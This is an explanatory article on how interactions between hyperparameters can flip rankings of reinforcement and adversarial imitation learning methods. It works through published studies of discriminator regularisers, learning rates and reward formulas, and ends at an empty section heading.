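# Why comparisons of learning algorithms can flip when hyperparameters interact, and how to run fairer comparisons

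## What is compared when two learning algorithms are compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, uses rewards to learn how to act. The agent observes its environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, picks an action and receives a number as its reward. Over many steps, it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Researchers mostly score agents by their average return.

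*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines imitation learning as the setting in which the agent has only recordings of an expert's behaviour, instead of a reward, and must learn a good policy by copying. Driving is a typical use because people can demonstrate good driving far more easily than they can write down a reward for it. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, says the agent learns from the difference between its actions and the expert's. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each situation. Adversarial imitation learning trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the agent when the discriminator can't.

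Return remains the usual measure even in imitation learning. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained agents without the tasks' own rewards, then scored them with those rewards. A return of 3,000 may be excellent in one task and poor in another, so researchers also rescale returns. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) subtract the return of a random policy, then divide by the difference between the expert's return and the random policy's. The random policy therefore scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

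Someone has to choose the hyperparameters before training starts. These include the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the network's weights, the batch size, the number of layers, and the regulariser (a technique that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely). A configuration assigns a value to every hyperparameter. Ten hyperparameters with three candidate values each give 59,049 configurations. Orsini and colleagues varied 57 hyperparameters in their first sweep, a set of training runs that covers many configurations.

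Two runs with the same configuration still produce different results. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the network's random initial weights and the different experience each agent happens to gather. The seed is the number that fixes this randomness. Results can vary widely across seeds, and their distribution can be skewed. When they trained 1,000 agents with DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on a small control task called Mountain Car, the average return was about −425, but the most common result was near −450, and some agents reached −250.

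They also compare agents to laboratory rats. An agent is like one rat. An algorithm with every hyperparameter set is like a subspecies, which produces many individuals that differ somewhat. An algorithm with its hyperparameters left open is like a species. Most papers that announce a better algorithm make a claim about species based on evidence from one or two subspecies of each.

### Performance as a function of method, settings and seed

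A score therefore belongs to a combination f(m, h, s), where m is the method, s is the seed and h is all the other settings. This notation holds the task fixed, but the task could also be treated as part of h. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that the best hyperparameters can vary dramatically from one game to the next.

Averaging over seeds s leaves F(m, h), the expected score of method m at setting h. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) set up the same kind of average for supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. They distinguish between benchmarks that rank trained predictors, which matter to someone shipping a product, and benchmarks that rank the learning algorithms that produced them, which research papers mostly study. A single excellent agent can settle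 a comparison of trained predictors, but not one of learning algorithms.

The choice of h usually affects scores more than the seed does. Omi and colleagues studied 731 pairings of an algorithm with a dataset and found that scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of them, or 83% after removing outlying configurations. The two kinds of variation were comparable only among the best quarter of configurations.

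For two methods A and B, let G(h) = F(A, h) − F(B, h) be the performance gap at setting h. The method and the setting interact if G(h) changes with h. The choice of method may itself be a hyperparameter, as when A and B are two regularisers inside one algorithm. An interaction then means that the effect of one hyperparameter on performance depends on the value of another.

Papers in this area often use the word "correlation" for an interaction, which a reader with some statistics will probably misread. For example, Orsini and colleagues describe a surprising correlation between the regulariser and the discriminator's learning rate. They mean that the effect of the learning rate on performance differs from one regulariser to another, and elsewhere in the same paper they call this an interaction. The two hyperparameters were not correlated in the ordinary statistical sense, because they drew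 the value of each hyperparameter at random and independently of the rest.

The correlation between a hyperparameter and the score can be near zero even when that hyperparameter clearly interacts with another. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Test accuracy correlated only weakly with the learning rate (0.08) and the batch size (−0.2). But a plot of accuracy against both showed a plateau along which learning rate and batch size rose together, with lower accuracy on either side. Raising the learning rate helped or hurt depending on the batch size, and the two effects largely cancelled in the overall correlation.

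### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a regulariser helps, and tries it at a high and a low learning rate. The scores below are made up and scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. Each represents an average over enough seeds to make noise negligible.

| | High learning rate | Low learning rate | Average of the two | Best of the two |
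|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the regulariser | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| No regulariser | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.675 | 0.85 |
| Gap | +0.30 | −0.07 | +0.115 | −0.05 |

The regulariser wins by a wide margin at the high learning rate, and it also wins on the average over the two rates, 0.79 against 0.675. It loses, 0.80 against 0.85, when each method uses its own best rate. All three conclusions follow correctly from the same four numbers. The regulariser makes training less sensitive to the learning rate but slightly lowers the best result. Whether that makes it better depends on whether someone will choose the learning rate carefully.

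Giving the two rates equal weight in the average is also a choice. If a share p of the runs uses the high rate, the regularised method averages 0.78 + 0.02p and the unregularised method 0.85 − 0.35p. The regularised method has the higher average only when p is above about 0.19. A researcher who put one run in ten at the high rate would report 0.782 with the regulariser and 0.815 without it, and would recommend leaving it out.

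### Three questions behind one comparison

The value of G(h) at a single h shows which method is better at that setting. This is the comparison a practitioner needs if they will use only that setting, for example when choosing between two code libraries and keeping the defaults. Patterson and colleagues think that reasonable, as long as the conclusion is about the two systems and not the algorithms inside them. In their example of how this design goes wrong, a supposedly new algorithm, "DeepQ", looks much better than DQN at Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, but DQN is using hyperparameters tuned for a different environment. When DQN is retuned for Lunar Lander, it improves greatly, and the results no longer support the claim that DeepQ is better.

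This has also happened in published research. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recounts a dispute over an Atari benchmark that allows little training data. SimPLe's developers reported that their method outperformed Rainbow, an established algorithm, but Van Hasselt and colleagues showed in 2019 that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger.

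*Which method is better over a stated distribution of settings?* The quantity is the average of G(h) over a distribution of h that the researcher specifies in advance. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) argue for this design in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They want to know which algorithms do well across many environments with little or no tuning for each one. So they require every algorithm to include a rule for setting its own hyperparameters, and in their experiments that rule is a fresh random draw for each run. A method that works only in a narrow range of settings therefore scores lower.

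They object that the usual practice of tuning first and reporting afterwards does not count the resources used for tuning. In their extreme example, someone declares every weight of the policy to be a hyperparameter. Tuning would then do all the learning, and an "algorithm" that does nothing would come out optimal.

That is a good argument against ignoring how much tuning an algorithm needs. But we still have to choose a distribution to draw settings from, and as we saw with the share p, that choice can determine which algorithm wins. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) doubt that researchers' choices of search space can be modeled as random, since it's unclear how anyone would pick the distribution. An average over settings is probably most useful when the distribution describes something real, such as the values that people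 without time to tune might try.

To find out which method is better after tuning, we give each method its own best setting and compare the largest value of F(A, h) with the largest value of F(B, h). Patterson and colleagues consider this useful for new algorithms, because if one performs badly even after extensive tuning, the problem is probably the algorithm itself. Eve and colleagues count the search for hyperparameters as part of the learning procedure, so a benchmark compares the whole process of tuning and then training. That answers part of Jordan and colleagues' objection, provided each method's search has a stated limit.

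In practice, nobody observes the largest value of F. A search returns the best configuration it found, which depends on the values it covered and on the tuning budget (the number of runs, or the amount of compute or data). Cooper and colleagues demonstrated this on an image-classification task with optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. They compared Adam, which adapts its step size for each weight, with non-adaptive rules such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD). When they left ε, one of Adam's minor hyperparameters, at its default, the non-adaptive rules performed better. When the search also covered ε, all the optimisers performed about equally. Both experiments reported the best result for each optimiser, so both appeared to compare tuned optimisers.

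Comparing two methods by their best scores can answer the wrong question, even when both have been tuned extensively. Patterson and colleagues mention data-centre cooling, where an operator can't realistically try even a handful of configurations on the live system. A method's best score is of little interest to that operator if it depends on a setting nobody will find.

More recently, Omi and colleagues studied algorithms that learn from recorded data without further interaction, including implicit Q-learning (IQL) and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). With published hyperparameters, or the nearest available ones, BCQ was ahead of IQL over 49 datasets. After tuning, IQL was ahead on both of their summary measures. They attribute the reversal to hyperparameter selection, which probably explains most of it. However, the untuned runs used the original code and the tuned runs used a common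 library, so implementation differences may also have contributed.

If a paper reports only that "A outperforms B", readers can't tell which of these questions it answers. The answer may differ for someone who will tune the hyperparameters, someone who won't, and someone who has to use one particular setting, so the paper needs to state which question it addresses.

### Gaps that change size and gaps that change sign

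Some interactions only make one method's lead larger or smaller. Others cause a ranking reversal, in which A beats B under one choice of the remaining settings and loses under another.

If G(h) is the same at every setting, there is no interaction, and all three questions have the same answer down to the decimal. If G(h) varies but stays positive, the size of A's lead depends on the question, but A wins regardless. It wins at each fixed setting, hence on every average over settings. It wins after tuning too, because at B's best setting A already scores higher than B, and A's own best setting can only add to that. So when the three questions name different winners, the gap must change sign somewhere. (This assumes that A and B range over the same settings. Often they don't: ε exists in Adam and has no counterpart in SGD.)

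A change of sign doesn't guarantee a different winner after tuning. If the 0.85 in the invented table were 0.79, the unregularised method would still win at the low rate, 0.79 to 0.78, but the regulariser would win after tuning, 0.80 to 0.79.

Medical statisticians have long had names for the two kinds of interaction. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* calls an interaction quantitative when a treatment helps every subgroup of patients but by different amounts, and qualitative when it helps one subgroup and is useless or harmful in another. *Quint*, which presents software for finding such subgroups, contrasts the search for qualitative interactions with the traditional question of a clinical trial, which treatment works best on average. Like such a trial, a comparison of algorithms averaged over hyperparameter settings can miss that the better choice depends on the setting.

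Bell and colleagues modelled the difference in accuracy between SGD and Adam as a function of the settings, which is G(h), and found that its sign changed. SGD with momentum led over a broad band of learning rates. Adam led below about 0.001 and seemed to lead again at the top of the range, though that result was less certain. The gap at fixed settings was large, but they concluded that the choice of optimiser may matter little to the final error once the learning rate is appropriate. Unlike Cooper and colleagues, they found almost no role for ε, possibly because their range for it ended at 0.0001. Adam's update approaches that of SGD with momentum only when ε is large compared with the gradient term it is added to in the denominator.

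Whether a gap changes size can also depend on the scale. Suppose A and B have returns of 20 and 10 at one setting, and 200 and 100 at another. The gap grows from 10 to 100, but on a logarithmic scale it stays the same, because A's return is twice B's at both settings. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a psychology paper, explains that some order-preserving change of scale can remove the interaction when the lines for the two conditions don't cross, but not when they do. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes a similar point about genes and environments, but warns that outliers can undermine it. Rescaling returns so that random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1 doesn't cause this problem within one task, because it shifts and stretches all the returns equally.

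The warning about outliers also applies to reinforcement learning, where methods are compared by their averages over seeds. For example, one method might return 100 on every seed, while another returns 10 on half of its seeds and 250 on the other half. The second method has the higher average return, 130 against 100, but the lower average base-10 logarithm of return, about 1.7 against 2. When returns are as skewed as DQN's on Mountain Car, the choice of summary can decide which method is ahead, even if no other setting changes.

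## How the discriminator's learning rate changes which regulariser looks best

The invented example of a regulariser at two learning rates resembles a real disagreement in adversarial imitation learning about whether the discriminator needs a regulariser at all. Two large studies, from 2020 and 2021, reached different conclusions using the same simulated robots. Their different discriminator learning rates probably explain part of the disagreement, though many other settings also differed.

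### The training loop

The discriminator takes a state s (what the agent observes) and an action a, and outputs D(s, a), an estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. Internally it computes an unbounded number h, the logit, and a sigmoid function squeezes h into the range from 0 to 1. In the setup of Orsini and colleagues, training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment with its current policy, and the program stores the experience in a replay buffer.
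2. The discriminator takes a gradient step on a batch with equal amounts of expert data and agent data.
3. The agent takes an ordinary reinforcement learning step, with a reward computed from D in place of the task's own reward.

Step 2 usually minimises the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −E_expert[ln D(s, a)] − E_agent[ln(1 − D(s, a))]

The first term is small when D is near 1 on the expert's data, and the second term is small when D is near 0 on the agent's data. A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of ln 2 per example, or about 0.69.

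Step 3 needs a formula that turns D into a reward. The original method, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), uses −ln(1 − D). A later one, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), uses ln D − ln(1 − D), which is the logit h. Orsini and colleagues also tried ln D.

| Discriminator's output D | GAIL reward, −ln(1 − D) | AIRL reward, ln D − ln(1 − D) | ln D |
|---|---|---|---|
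| 0.01 (looks like the agent) | 0.01 | −4.60 | −4.61 |
| 0.5 (undecided) | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 0.99 (looks like the expert) | 4.61 | 4.60 | −0.01 |

All three rise with D, so they push the agent towards behaviour that resembles the expert's, but they differ in sign. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that, when the discriminator is optimal, h is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the expert visits a state-action pair and how often the agent does. The AIRL reward is then positive for pairs the agent visits less often than the expert and negative for pairs it visits more often. If the agent matched the expert exactly, D would be 0.5 everywhere.

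### When the discriminator is too accurate

The agent needs a reward that distinguishes its better attempts from its worse ones. A very accurate discriminator doesn't provide this early in training, when everything the agent does is bad. It outputs nearly 0 for all the agent's attempts, so the GAIL reward is nearly 0 for all of them too.

*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) explains that a policy stops improving when every action earns the same reward. The policy gradient is an average of ∇ln π(a|s), the direction that makes an action more likely, weighted by the reward that follows. If that weight is the same constant c for every action, the average is c·Σπ∇ln π = c·∇Σπ, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The AIRL reward doesn't flatten in the same way, because h has no bounds, but it can become very large and steep.

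Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that a discriminator that overfits the expert's data produces a steep reward, with narrow peaks at the recorded expert pairs and little elsewhere. They think this hurts off-policy algorithms most. These algorithms reuse old experience, while on-policy algorithms learn only from what the current policy has just done. The off-policy agents in their study train a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, and they update each estimate partly from the critic's estimates for later steps. A peak in the reward can then become a peak in the critic, and training pushes the policy towards it. A single peak has less influence when an algorithm instead sums rewards over a whole episode.

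Keeping the discriminator's accuracy low isn't enough on its own. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a tabletop ball game, GAIL's discriminator had 55–60% accuracy and a loss of about 0.68, barely better than guessing. Training was stable, but the agent still played badly. The discriminator had learned that experts keep their peg close to the ball, which is true but isn't enough to play well. Its input was single moments with no history, so it couldn't directly judge a sequence of moves.

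### Ways to restrain the discriminator

Orsini and colleagues tested seven regularisers. The first three came from adversarial training, and dropout and weight decay are standard in supervised learning.

- **Gradient penalty** adds λ(‖∇D(x)‖ − k)² to the loss, where x is a random blend of an expert example and an agent example. It pulls the slope of the discriminator towards k, usually 0 or 1.
- **Spectral normalisation** divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that no layer can magnify a difference between two inputs.
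- **PUGAIL** ("positive-unlabelled" GAIL) assumes that a share η of the agent's data already looks like the expert's. Its loss is η·E_expert[−ln D] + max(−β, E_agent[−ln(1 − D)] − η·E_expert[−ln(1 − D)]), which subtracts the contribution of that share from the agent's term. The threshold β limits how far the subtraction can go.
- **Dropout** sets random inputs and hidden units to zero during training.
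- **Weight decay** shrinks all the weights a little at every update. The best coefficient here was 10, far above the usual values in supervised learning.
- **The entropy bonus** lowers the loss for outputs near 0.5.
- **Mixup** trains the discriminator on blends of expert and agent examples, with labels blended in the same proportion.

Gradient penalty and spectral normalisation are both meant to make the discriminator Lipschitz continuous, which limits how much its output can change for a given change in its input.

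### Blondé and colleagues: the gradient penalty is necessary

Blondé and colleagues started from an off-policy descendant of GAIL and trained it on simulated walking and balancing robots. Each agent had 10 demonstrations from a trained expert, with only every twentieth step kept. Each experiment used five base seeds and ran for 12 or 48 hours.

Without the gradient penalty, the agents collected hardly any reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped considerably more, but all these agents stayed far below the expert. Agents with the gradient penalty came close to expert performance. The penalty made a large difference in every environment except the easiest, a balancing task. PUGAIL failed in every environment. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, its return levelled off near 1,000,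 while the expert averaged about 4,100.

They concluded that the penalty is empirically "necessary and sufficient" for near-expert performance in off-policy adversarial imitation "in our computational setting". That qualification matters because they had already found that the penalty was not necessary with on-policy training. There, agents without it reached their peak earlier on Ant and HalfCheetah, two of the harder robots, while agents with it were faster on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. So on Ant and HalfCheetah, switching from off-policy to on-policy training reverses whether agents do better with or without the penalty, at least for speed of learning.

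The off-policy comparison also favoured the gradient penalty. Blondé and colleagues describe their version with the penalty as tuned for peak performance, and every other version used the same hyperparameters unless they say otherwise. They also searched over the penalty's strength and target slope. The agents without the penalty therefore trained with hyperparameters chosen for a different method, much like the badly tuned DQN in the Lunar Lander example.

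One of the inherited values was a discriminator learning rate of 5·10⁻⁴, twice the rate of the policy and the critic.

### Orsini and colleagues: half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues sampled a great many configurations so that their results would not depend on just one. They used five locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid) and five tasks in which a simulated five-fingered hand turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. The door and hammer tasks each came in two versions, one with demonstrations from a trained agent and one with demonstrations from people.

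Their first sweep, called *wide*, drew 12,083 random configurations for each task, or about 121,000 agents. They then removed options that were clearly poor and ran the *main* sweep, with 43 hyperparameters and 25,334 configurations per task, or about 253,000 agents. On Ant, this pruning raised the score that a tenth of the configurations exceeded from 0.18 to 0.90, on the scale where the expert scores 1. Further experiments brought the total past 500,000 agents.

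The 43 hyperparameters included the discriminator's regulariser, which had eight options (one was no regulariser), and the discriminator's learning rate, which had six values from 10⁻⁶ to 3·10⁻⁴. Each combination of regulariser and learning rate appeared in about 530 configurations per task, which differed in the other hyperparameters.

Spectral normalisation did best on average across the tasks, judged by a high percentile of each option's scores. Gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were slightly behind, with equal results. PUGAIL, the entropy bonus and using no regulariser did worse. This ranking already casts doubt on a special role for the gradient penalty, since dropout and weight decay, two ordinary techniques from supervised learning, did as well.

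The comparison changed when Orsini and colleagues split the results by the discriminator's learning rate. With PUGAIL, the entropy bonus or no regulariser, performance rose significantly as the rate fell and was best at 10⁻⁶. The best rates for the agent were between 10⁻⁴ and 3·10⁻⁴, so these discriminators did best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. Because 10⁻⁶ was the lowest value in the sweep, they ran another with lower rates, which did no better. With the other regularisers, performance depended only weakly on the rate and was best at 3·10⁻⁵.

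This interaction biases the overall ranking. Only one configuration in six had a rate of 10⁻⁶, so the sweep tested the three rate-sensitive options mostly at rates that suit them poorly. Orsini and colleagues say that this sensitivity causes the performance gap "to some degree", and that the gap may be smaller when each option gets an appropriate rate.

Most of the regularisers also have hyperparameters of their own, such as the dropout rate, and sampling these at random could have put the more sensitive regularisers at a disadvantage. But when Orsini and colleagues used the best values for each regulariser, the relative ranking did not change as it had with the discriminator's learning rate.

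### Why a low learning rate might act as a regulariser

Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low learning rate acts as a regulariser when nothing inside the network does. They note that the two regularisers that benefit from it, PUGAIL and the entropy bonus, change only the loss, not the network's internals.

This is plausible because both studies trained the discriminator with Adam, which typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each update. To move by 1, a weight needs roughly a million updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but only about 2,000 at the 5·10⁻⁴ used by Blondé and colleagues. At the lower rate, the discriminator is unlikely to develop sharp peaks around a few hundred expert examples before training ends.

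This is still a suspicion, because no experiment in the paper isolates the mechanism. The distinction is also somewhat unclear. Gradient penalty adds a term to the loss, and Mixup changes only the training examples and their labels, yet neither was very sensitive to the learning rate. A better distinction might be whether a technique controls the discriminator's behaviour *between* the training examples. Gradient penalty and Mixup both do, since they work on blends of expert and agent data, whereas the entropy bonus acts only on the discriminator's outputs at the examples.

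When the demonstrations came from humans rather than trained agents, discriminators did better with lower learning rates and fewer hidden units, and regularisers helped more. Orsini and colleagues infer that discriminators overfit more easily to human quirks.

### The second interaction: observation normalisation

Observation normalisation rescales each input to have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Orsini and colleagues compared no normalisation, a fixed version based on the demonstrations, and an online version based on what the agent has seen so far. The same choice applied to all the networks, including the discriminator. It often mattered more than the choice of reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm, and normalisation could help or hurt depending on the task.

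Input normalisation also interacted strongly with the regulariser in some environments, such as Ant. The paper doesn't explain why, but units are likely part of the reason. Suppose a joint angle varies by only 0.01 and normalisation multiplies it by 100. Limiting the discriminator's slope to 1 with respect to the normalised input then allows a slope of 100 with respect to the original angle. The same gradient penalty or spectral normalisation is therefore much stricter without input normalisation. An entropy bonus doesn't limit the slope, so the change of units doesn't affect it in this way.

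The measured effect of batch size depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. In a further sweep, smaller batches did better at a fixed replay ratio, the average number of times the agent reuses each piece of experience. But with the replay ratio fixed, smaller batches also mean more frequent updates. At a ratio of 256, a batch size of 64 gives four updates per environment step, while a batch size of 1,024 gives one update every four steps. When Orsini and colleagues compared batch sizes at one update per step, performance hardly depended on batch size, so the apparent advantage of small batches came mostly from the more frequent updates.

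### The final runs, and what changed order

Orsini and colleagues compared the regularisers under good conditions by taking the best value of each hyperparameter from the main sweep and training with each regulariser in turn. The resulting agent used soft actor-critic (SAC, an off-policy algorithm), the AIRL reward and a small discriminator with one 64-unit layer. Choosing values one by one can miss interactions, as they acknowledge, so they swept the discriminator's learning rate and observation normalisation again, since both were known to cause such interactions. They kept the best variant for each regulariser in each environment. The learning curves average 30 seeds.

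On the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), regularisers helped little or not at all, and agents without one performed excellently. On the harder tasks, several regularisers usually performed about equally well. Spectral normalisation was among the best on every task except the two with human demonstrations, where PUGAIL beat it.

The ranking did not reverse when the learning rate changed. On the easy tasks, "no regulariser" went from trailing to roughly level, and spectral normalisation stayed at or near the top in eight of the ten tasks. PUGAIL's lead on the human demonstrations is a real change from its poor overall average, but the lead covers only two tasks, while the average covers ten. The demonstrations, the learning rate and the normalisation could each have contributed.

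The results do refute a general claim that off-policy adversarial imitation needs a gradient penalty, for which one good counterexample is enough. Those four easy tasks are also ones on which Blondé and colleagues had found the penalty indispensable. They don't refute what Blondé and colleagues found in their own setting, which Orsini and colleagues never reproduced. The settings differ in many ways:

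| Setting | Blondé and colleagues | Orsini and colleagues, best values |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's learning rate | 5·10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ with PUGAIL, entropy bonus or no regulariser; 3·10⁻⁵ otherwise |
| Agent's learning rate | 2.5·10⁻⁴ | 3·10⁻⁴ |
| Discriminator's hidden layers | two, 100 units each | one, 64 units |
| Replay buffer | 100,000 steps | 3 million steps |
| Observation normalisation | policy and critic, but not discriminator | all networks or none, depending on the task |
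| Reward | −ln(1 − D) | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
| PUGAIL's η | 0.25 | 0.7 |

The learning rate is the most obvious possible explanation for the disagreement. For a discriminator with no regulariser, Blondé and colleagues used a rate 500 times the one that Orsini and colleagues found best. That rate is above the range Orsini and colleagues sampled, so they have no data on it. But the replay buffer could also contribute. Blondé and colleagues used one a third of the smallest size that Orsini and colleagues tried, and Orsini and colleagues found that larger buffers of agent data helped the discriminator. Spectral normalisation is a less likely explanation. Blondé and colleagues list it as on by default in the discriminator, but their agents without the gradient penalty did badly whether it was on or off.

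One could test this directly with little effort by switching off the gradient penalty in Blondé and colleagues' code and lowering the discriminator's learning rate to 10⁻⁶. If the agents learned to walk, the learning rate would explain the disagreement. Otherwise, the buffer and the normalisation would be the next things to test.

### A clearer reversal: the choice of reward function

The best reward formula depends more clearly on other settings, and the reason is well understood. In five of the ten tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or the hand drops the pen. When the discriminator is undecided (D = 0.5), the GAIL reward is 0.69 per step, so an agent that stays upright for 1,000 steps collects about 693 and one that falls after 10 steps collects about 7. Under ln D, the same two agents get about −693 and −7, so falling immediately scores higher. In both cases the discriminator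 gives no information about the expert, and the agent learns to stay upright or fall only from the sign of the reward.

An *absorbing state* is used to remove this bias. When an episode would end, the program instead moves the agent into a special state that leads only back to itself, so falling no longer stops the rewards. The program does the same in the demonstrations. The discriminator can also learn that the expert, who doesn't fall, never enters that state, which helps it distinguish an early failure from the expert's behaviour.

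Orsini and colleagues compared the reward functions with and without the absorbing state. Without it, the GAIL reward, −ln(1 − D), did much better than the others on the tasks where episodes can end early. With it, that advantage disappeared, and the AIRL reward was the best in every environment with demonstrations from a trained agent. The GAIL reward underperformed on Humanoid and the pen task. A researcher who compared reward functions only without the absorbing state would have recommended the GAIL reward for these tasks, largely because it gives agents reward for staying upright.

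Blondé and colleagues found that −ln(1 − D) gave "by far the best results". By the account above, the AIRL reward should have done best, because they had synthetic demonstrations and used the absorbing state in every experiment on reward formulas. The gap narrowed on HalfCheetah, the only robot in their suite that can't end an episode early, which suggests that the sign of the reward still influenced their agents. Other differences between the two studies evidently also affect which reward formula works best.

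The newer experiments by Chirra and colleagues fit the episode-length explanation. On simulated robots with episodes fixed at 1,000 steps, the AIRL reward did slightly better than GAIL's. On MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games where episodes can end at any time, the AIRL reward and ln D both did poorly. Chirra and colleagues attribute the poor results to mostly negative rewards, which encourage the agent to end the game. All the methods shared one set of hyperparameters. But the two groups of tasks differ in much more than episode length, so this is weaker evidence than switching the absorbing state on and off within the same task.

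A fourth formula, FAIRL, uses −h·eʰ as the reward. Orsini and colleagues dropped it after the wide sweep because it did much worse than the rest, mainly due to poor performance with off-policy algorithms. Its exponential term can produce very large rewards, and clipping them helped significantly. So its elimination depended on which algorithms and clipping thresholds were in the sweep.

### Human demonstrations change the order again

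On the door and hammer tasks, Orsini and colleagues could compare demonstrations from trained agents with demonstrations from people in the same environment. The AIRL reward was best with the trained agents' demonstrations, and −ln(1 − D) was best with the human ones. The best input for the discriminator also depended on the source of the demonstrations. Showing it the expert's actions as well as the states helped on most tasks with demonstrations from trained agents, but leaving the actions out was better with human demonstrations.

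They explain that the agent can't copy the human operators exactly. The operators decided for themselves when a task was finished, so their recordings vary in length, while the agent's episodes always last 200 steps. With an optimal discriminator, the AIRL reward minimises a divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) that becomes infinite if the agent visits any state that the expert never visits. The GAIL reward minimises one that never exceeds ln 2. When some mismatch is unavoidable, a bounded penalty is probably less harmful.

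This is a plausible account of two environments, but Orsini and colleagues say that general conclusions are hard to draw from so few. They also suspect that some of the hammer recordings show failed attempts. The best agent on the human hammer task finished with a score of 5.55, on a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the human demonstrations score 1. An agent that scores so far above the demonstrators is no longer copying them closely, so the ranking on that task reflects success at hammering more than how closely the agents imitate people.

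### Regularisers in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still support regularisation in general but disagree about particular regularisers. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses an algorithm that penalises large rewards and keeps the policy close to a reference. It proves that the regularised gap between agent and expert shrinks at a rate of 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N is the number of expert recordings. The bound holds for fixed regularisation strengths, and it doesn't show whether dropout will beat a gradient penalty or which learning rate to use with either.

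*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalisation of the discriminator appeared to improve stability and performance, in line with Orsini and colleagues. The observation was made during development, without a rigorous statistical test.

*DecompGAIL* (2025), which trains simulated road users to behave realistically, found that a gradient penalty modestly improved an older algorithm, PS-GAIL, but made the paper's new method less realistic overall. The paper's explanation is that collisions and leaving the road depend on sharp boundaries, which a penalty on steep slopes blurs. The new method stayed well ahead of PS-GAIL even when PS-GAIL had the penalty, so the ranking of the two methods didn't change. The penalty's weight was fixed at 1 throughout, and a smaller weight might have done less harm.

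Chirra and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a regulariser can decide which method wins. They had a language model propose new formulas for turning h into a reward, and kept the ones that brought the agent closest to the expert. The winner, DAIL, pays 0.5·sigmoid(h)·(tanh(h) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. They then compared it with the GAIL reward on three MinAtar games under five regularisation schemes, with hyperparameters taken from Orsini and colleagues. These are the average scores, on the scale from random policy to expert:

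| Discriminator's regulariser | GAIL reward | DAIL reward | DAIL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 | +0.12 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 | +0.20 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 | +0.48 |

DAIL scores higher than GAIL under three schemes and lower under two. Without a regulariser, the gap is about the size of the uncertainty, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. DAIL's deficit with the entropy bonus is clearer, but it comes entirely from Asterix, where DAIL scored 0.12 and GAIL 0.48. They were nearly tied on the other two games.

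Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall in the study by Orsini and colleagues, but here it is the worst for the GAIL reward by a wide margin. GAIL does best with no regulariser at all. These agents played games and trained with PPO, a nearly on-policy algorithm, whereas the main sweep of Orsini and colleagues used robots and only off-policy algorithms. Blondé and colleagues also found that on-policy training didn't need a regulariser. But hyperparameters that worked for robots may be wrong for these games, and the table doesn't show how each regulariser would do at other discriminator learning rates. GAIL's 0.32 could reflect how spectral normalisation performs in games, or it could be the result of using settings chosen for something else.

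DAIL also had an advantage in part of the table, because the search that produced it ran on Space Invaders, one of the three games, with the discriminator's hyperparameters fixed and a gradient penalty as the default regulariser. Its lead in the gradient-penalty row is therefore the least surprising of the three leads. On Breakout, which the search did not use, DAIL still led under the gradient penalty, by 1.01 to 0.85.

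## Checking which hyperparameters interact

Orsini and colleagues split the results of a sweep by the discriminator's learning rate and found that it affected their ranking of regularisers. Anyone can do the same with the records of a sweep that changed several hyperparameters at once. A sweep that changes one hyperparameter while the others stay at their defaults contains no information about interactions, however many runs it has.

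### Plotting one hyperparameter at several values of another

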